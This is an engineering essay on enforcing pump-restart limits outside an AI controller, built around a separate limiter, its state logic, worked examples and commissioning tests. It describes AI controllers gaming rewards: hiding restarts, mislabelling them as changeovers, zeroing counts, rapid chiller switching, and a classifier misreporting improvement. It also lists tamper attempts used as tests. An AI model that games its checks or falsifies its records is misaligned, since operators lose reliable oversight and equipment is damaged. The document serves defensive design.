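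## Keeping the limit outside the AI controller

An engineer could try to discourage repeated recovery within the AI controller by penalizing each restart more heavily in its reward or by putting the restart count in its prompt. Either measure might reduce restarts, but neither guarantees that they stop. Conventional logic can guarantee this by keeping a count that the AI controller can read but not change and blocking restarts once the count reaches the limit, as long as every start has to pass through that logic.

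### What an uncounted restart is worth

Suppose training gives an AI controller one point for each minute of feed to the column. A restart stops the feed for two minutes, and a lockout stops it for two hours, until a technician arrives. Once the pump has used up its restarts, the controller loses 120 points for a lockout but only 2 for an uncounted restart. Keeping a restart off the count therefore saves 118 points, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Without intending to deceive anyone, the controller might learn to lower the flow instead of restarting the pump, label a restart as a planned changeover or, if it has write access, set the count to zero.

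Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller that exploited a flawed objective in a similar way. They simulated a building with two chillers, which cool its water, and only one needed to run at a time. They wanted the controller to alternate between them every few hours, because frequent starts wear chillers out. In each five-minute step, the reward gave up to 30 points for using both chillers equally and at most 4 for saving energy. A controller that ran one chiller for the first four hours earned no balance points in that time, while one that ran each chiller for five minutes had the full 30 after ten minutes.

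One of the learned controllers switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, which damages them. It scored higher than a controller that left each chiller on for hours, although the slower controller used 10% less energy. Wong and colleagues had tried penalising frequent switching, but the agents then struggled to learn anything useful. The team got the slower behaviour by splitting the job between two agents, one of which could leave the chillers alone for up to four hours at a time.

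The chillers' on-off record showed the problem, but the score did not. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of a task, such as a restart count, separately from the training reward.

Making the controller more capable may not help. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. Five of them led to worse results on the real goal, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly as the models grew larger. For example, when rewarded for average traffic speed, small models let cars merge onto a highway. Larger models stopped the merging cars, which sped up the main road but left those cars' passengers stuck. A plant that upgrades its AI controller could see a similar change long after commissioning.

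These examples come from simulations of controllers trained on a numerical reward. A language model can still exploit gaps in its instructions even if it was never trained on uptime. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this behaviour in eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

### Read access without write access

The AI controller's memory is a poor place to keep a count of restarts, even if the controller's objective is sound. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a building controller in which a learning program starts at 02:00 each night and can replace the controller's model with a new one. A count that covers a week could therefore span seven models. A language-model agent may keep its history as text in a prompt, and summarizing that text can drop an old restart.

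Ali and colleagues built their safety limits so that training cannot adjust any layer of them, and they measure energy savings "with an instrument the system cannot touch". Their controller has so far run only in shadow mode on 104 units, logging its commands without carrying them out, so the limits have not yet restrained a real valve under its control.

Letting an AI controller read the restart count is useful, because a controller that can see two recent restarts on pump A can choose pump B or suggest an inspection. It could also learn to stay just under the limit, for example by lowering the flow until an old restart no longer counts, so the limit has to cover such actions too. Letting the controller change the count is much worse, because it could improve the record by resetting the count to zero without fixing the pump. Similarly, in a small test world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017),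 an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes can earn the maximum reward by standing on a square that makes them all look watered.

### A limiter for two feed pumps

The following design enforces a recovery limit for feed pumps A and B, which share an inlet strainer. One pump runs while the other is a spare. The limiter is a small industrial controller, separate from the computer that runs the AI, and it keeps these counts:

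| Count | What it covers | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, for each motor | Starts in the last 10 minutes | 1 | That motor has to wait |
| Long, for each pump | Recoveries from that pump's trips in its last 168 hours of running | 3 | The next trip bars that pump |
| Shared, for the pair | All recoveries in the last 24 hours | 3 | The next trip locks out both pumps |

If pump A trips and the controller starts pump B, the short count rises for B, whose motor has just heated up, and the long count rises for A, which may have a defect. The motor's own thermal relay can still require a wait of more than ten minutes.

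Power dips need an exception because four in a stormy hour would otherwise lock out two healthy pumps. If the voltage relay at the plant's substation recorded a dip at the moment of the trip, the long and shared counts rise by no more than 1 an hour. The exception depends on the relay, so the AI controller can't invoke it by attributing a trip to the power supply. A loose connection at the pump would not register at the substation, so a trip it caused would count in full.

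A pump can start only with a permission signal from the limiter. The wiring that closes each pump's contactor runs through a contact in the limiter, and this contact closes for five seconds when the limiter permits a start. A holding circuit then keeps the contactor closed. If the limiter fails, running pumps keep running, but no stopped pump can start. The trip signal still opens the contactor directly.

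The limiter is always in one of four states:

| State | Who may request a restart | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The AI controller, the basic control system or an operator | A pump trips |
| Recovering | The same | An hour of normal running, or a count that reaches 2 |
| Restricted | The basic control system or an operator | An hour of normal running with the long and shared counts below 2 and no pump barred, or a lockout |
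| Locked out | Nobody | A person inspects the pumps, records the cause and resets the limiter on site, which leads to Restricted |

In the Restricted state, the basic control system also holds the flow at a fixed setpoint and ignores the AI controller's changes. The AI controller's requests arrive on their own connection, so the limiter can recognise them without relying on a label. The logic is short:

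```
when pump q trips:
    failed = q
    if long[q] >= 3: bar pump q; call a person
    if shared >= 3 or both pumps are barred:
        state = LOCKED OUT; call a person
    else if state = RUNNING: state = RECOVERING
    save the state

when a system requests a start of pump p after a trip:
    if state = LOCKED OUT or pump p is barred: block
    if state = RESTRICTED and the AI made the request: block
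    if short[p] >= 1: block until the motor has cooled
    add 1 to short[p], long[failed] and shared
    if long[failed] >= 2 or shared >= 2:
        state = RESTRICTED; request an inspection
    save the counts and the state
    close the permission contact of pump p for 5 seconds

when a pump has run normally for 60 minutes:
    if state is not LOCKED OUT and no pump is barred
       and both long counts < 2 and shared < 2:
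        state = RUNNING; save the state
```

The limiter saves the new count before it closes the contact. If the power fails between those two steps, the count includes a start that never happened, which is safer than missing a real one. Planned changeovers also need permission, but they add only to the short count.

When a person records a repair, they lower the pump's long count to 1 and clear the shared count. Because the long count is 1 rather than 0, the pump's next trip restricts the AI controller again and brings the technician back.

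### A week of events

In this example, pump A has a loose wire at its pressure sensor, and the shared strainer clogs on Saturday.

| Time | Event | Response | Long A | Long B | Shared | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:00 | A pocket of gas trips A | AI controller restarts A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Recovering, Running an hour later |
| Wed 10:00 | The loose wire trips A | AI controller restarts A | 2 | 0 | 1 | Restricted |
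| Thu 03:00 | The wire trips A again | Basic control system restarts A | 3 | 0 | 2 | Restricted |
| Fri 08:00 | The wire trips A again | Limiter bars A, basic control system starts B | 4 | 0 | 1 | Restricted |
| Fri 11:00 | Technician tightens the wire | Limiter lifts the bar on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Running |
| Sat 22:00 | The clogged strainer trips B | AI controller starts A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Recovering |
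| Sat 22:12 | The strainer trips A | AI controller starts B | 2 | 1 | 2 | Restricted |
| Sat 22:24 | The strainer trips B | Basic control system starts A | 2 | 2 | 3 | Restricted |
| Sat 22:36 | The strainer trips A | No start | 2 | 2 | 3 | Locked out |
| Sun 00:40 | Technician cleans the strainer and resets | Technician starts A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Restricted, Running an hour later |

The technician who responded to Wednesday's inspection request found the wire making good contact and repaired nothing, so the count stayed the same. If the AI controller had received a new model at 02:00 on Thursday, that model might have treated the trip an hour later as the first, but the limiter would still have blocked its request.

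The feed was off for about two hours that week, nearly all of it after the lockout on Saturday. If the pumps had kept alternating every 12 minutes until the day shift arrived at 06:00 on Monday, they would have started over 150 more times. The shared count prevented only three of those starts, because without it the long counts would have barred both pumps by 23:12.

Monday's harmless gas pocket used up one of pump A's three recoveries. That happened to get the loose wire discovered one trip sooner, but on a healthy pump it would have brought a false escalation closer.

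### Meta's software controller

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, uses a comparable design in software. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system that classifies data so that the right privacy rules apply. A field called "age" might hold a person's age, for example, or a limit on how long an item may stay in temporary storage. A tuning controller oversees attempts to improve the classifier, and it has five states:

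- Observing, while it gathers data
- Maintaining, while the improvements are healthy
- Conserving, when the gains slow down
- Pausing, when quality becomes a concern
- Diagnosing, when there is a fundamental problem and tuning has to halt

The controller can move from Pausing back to the healthier states when quality recovers, but it cannot leave Diagnosing automatically. Once a systemic fault repeats, Meta halts the loop and hands it to a person instead of retrying again.

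The equivalent for the pumps is the locked-out state, which engineers can easily leave out. Ali and colleagues' building controller automatically loses active control if it violates its limits too often, but it can regain control after as little as five hours if its predicted violation rate is low enough. A pump controller with that rule could lose and regain control every day.

Two more of Meta's methods would work in a plant. A detector ends tuning runs in which a classifier switches back and forth between two prompts without improving, much as the shared count stops two pumps from alternating. Meta also evaluates the classifier against human-reviewed labels. In one tuning run, the classifier seemed to improve when scored against the model's own earlier labels, but the reviewed labels showed that it was drifting away from the policy. Plant operators should be equally wary of an AI controller's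 report that it has fixed a pump.

Stopping and retrying have different consequences in a plant, though. Locking out both pumps stops the feed, while Meta's classifier can keep applying its approved rules if the tuning halts. A failed start heats a motor, whereas a wasted retry uses computing time. Meta can also replay an old decision from stored inputs, but a technician may never see a loose wire fail. Meta reports saving thousands of classification calls per stalled run, but not how many repeats lead to Diagnosing or how often the controller halts without good reason.

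### Several agents and unlabelled recoveries

If several AI agents work on the same process, the limiter gives them one shared allowance and permits one start at a time. Ali and colleagues apply the same principle to valves. Their controller can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points per command, measured from the last command carried out, whoever issued it. If each agent measured from its own last command, one agent could move the valve a long way in a single step after another had changed its position.

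An agent can restore the feed without a restart, for example by opening a bypass from another tank, which doesn't operate the pumps' contactors. The limiter can detect this by measuring the flow into the column. If the flow returns within an hour of a trip and no permitted start accounts for it, the limiter adds 1 to the shared count. This is only a backup check, because it misses failed attempts, which restore no flow.

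The AI controller can prevent a trip by lowering the flow setpoint, so the limiter also has to monitor the inlet pressure alarm. If the AI controller lowers the setpoint within an hour of that alarm or of a trip, the shared count and the running pump's long count each rise by 1. At a count of 2, the AI controller loses control of the setpoint and maintenance receives an inspection request. The pump keeps running, and an operator can still lower the flow if the process needs it.

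### Updates and equipment that must keep running

Replacing the AI model does not affect the counts, because they are stored in a different device. The software version in the recovery record lets an engineer check whether the trips began after an update. Updating the limiter is riskier, since new software could lose or misread the counts. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex, will require machinery to collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration. It will also require a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. The software in an ordinary pump limiter may not qualify as safety software, but the same records would show whether someone had changed its limits.

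If locking out a pump could cause an accident, as with a pump that cools a reactor, the pump needs a different locked-out state. Once the pump reaches its restart limit, the limiter blocks the AI controller's requests but still lets the basic control system restart the pump. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar fallback in field experiments on two commercial buildings, where a learned cooling controller handed control back to the conventional control sequence if it had no safe action. The plant's hazard analysis should determine which pumps get this version of the lockout, and neither the AI controller nor an operator on shift should be able to switch a pump from one version to the other.

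Wong and colleagues' experiments include a small example of the same danger. The researchers allowed one set of agents to switch chillers only once an hour. The limit protected the chillers from rapid switching, but the agents sometimes turned off both to save energy, and the limit then kept them off while the building became too warm.

### Commissioning tests

CISA advises plants to test AI systems first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then in production. The limiter can go through the same stages. On a test bench with simulated pumps and a fast clock, engineers can run a week of faults in minutes. On the real pumps, a relay in the pressure sensor's circuit can imitate a loose wire by opening on a schedule.

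| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| The sensor circuit opens 20 seconds after every start | No motor starts twice within ten minutes, and both pumps lock out at the fourth trip |
| Pump A's circuit opens after every 40 hours of running | The limiter bars pump A at its fourth trip |
| Inlet pressure falls 12 minutes after either pump starts | Both pumps lock out at the fourth trip |
| Four recorded power dips, 15 minutes apart | Four restarts, with the long and shared counts up by 1 |
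| The limiter's power fails after it saves a count but before it permits the start | The count is unchanged when the power returns, and no pump starts by itself |
| Someone disconnects the permission wire while a pump runs | The pump keeps running, and neither pump can start |

Timing matters in the power-loss test. If the critical moment lasts 10 milliseconds in a one-second start sequence, a cut at a random time has a 1% chance of hitting it. Engineers would need 299 random cuts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, so it is better to have a test program trigger the cut during that moment.

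To check that the AI controller can't clear the count, a tester should use the AI controller's own account and network connection and try to:

- write a new value to each count
- resend a recorded reset message
- restart the limiter or load new software onto it
- label a restart as a planned changeover
- move the limiter's clock forward by a day

Every attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. The clock is easy to overlook, but moving it forward by 24 hours would empty the shared count without changing the stored restarts. The tester should repeat these attempts after every change to the network, since a new remote maintenance connection could provide a way around the limiter.

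### Whether a fixed limit wastes a good diagnosis

The main objection to this design is that the limiter applies the same limit to a well-informed AI controller as to a simple timer. If the AI controller has good evidence that the fourth trip came from another pocket of gas, a lockout needlessly loses two hours of production. AI diagnosis can be fairly accurate. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios.

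But accuracy at the first trip is a poor guide to accuracy at the fourth. If a diagnosis is right and leads to a repair, the fault doesn't come back, so the cases that reach the limit include a large share of the mistakes. Suppose that an AI controller diagnoses a harmless cause and is right 90% of the time. With the trip rates used earlier, a healthy pump has four or more trips in 0.6% of weeks and a pump with a recurring fault in 92%. After four trips in a week, the odds that the pump has a recurring fault are

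(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.006) = 17 to 1

or about 94%. That is well above the 10% at which escalation was worthwhile in the earlier cost example, and above the 74% for a pump whose stoppage shuts down the whole column. Repeating the same diagnosis at each trip adds little, because the same misleading symptoms can produce the same mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most of the wrong diagnoses involved faults with similar early symptoms.

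The AI controller may have new evidence at the fourth trip, such as a gas detector reading. If that evidence is reliable, engineers can build it into the limiter, as they did with the voltage relay. Meta does something similar when its language model finds a stable pattern, which becomes a fixed rule only after tests on reviewed data and a trial that doesn't affect live decisions. A person must approve any rule that could weaken protection. Adding a rule this way takes longer than letting the AI controller extend its own limit, but the rule works the same way every time.

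A diagnosis can safely lower the limit. If the AI controller recognises a clogged strainer at the first trip, it can request an inspection then, and the limiter can respond as though a count had reached 2. In the earlier example, a mistaken request costs $2,000 for a technician's visit, while leaving a recurring fault alone costs $18,000. The request should not be able to stop a pump, because a faulty or hacked AI controller could then shut down the plant by reporting imaginary faults. The handover message to the technician should also include the diagnosis.
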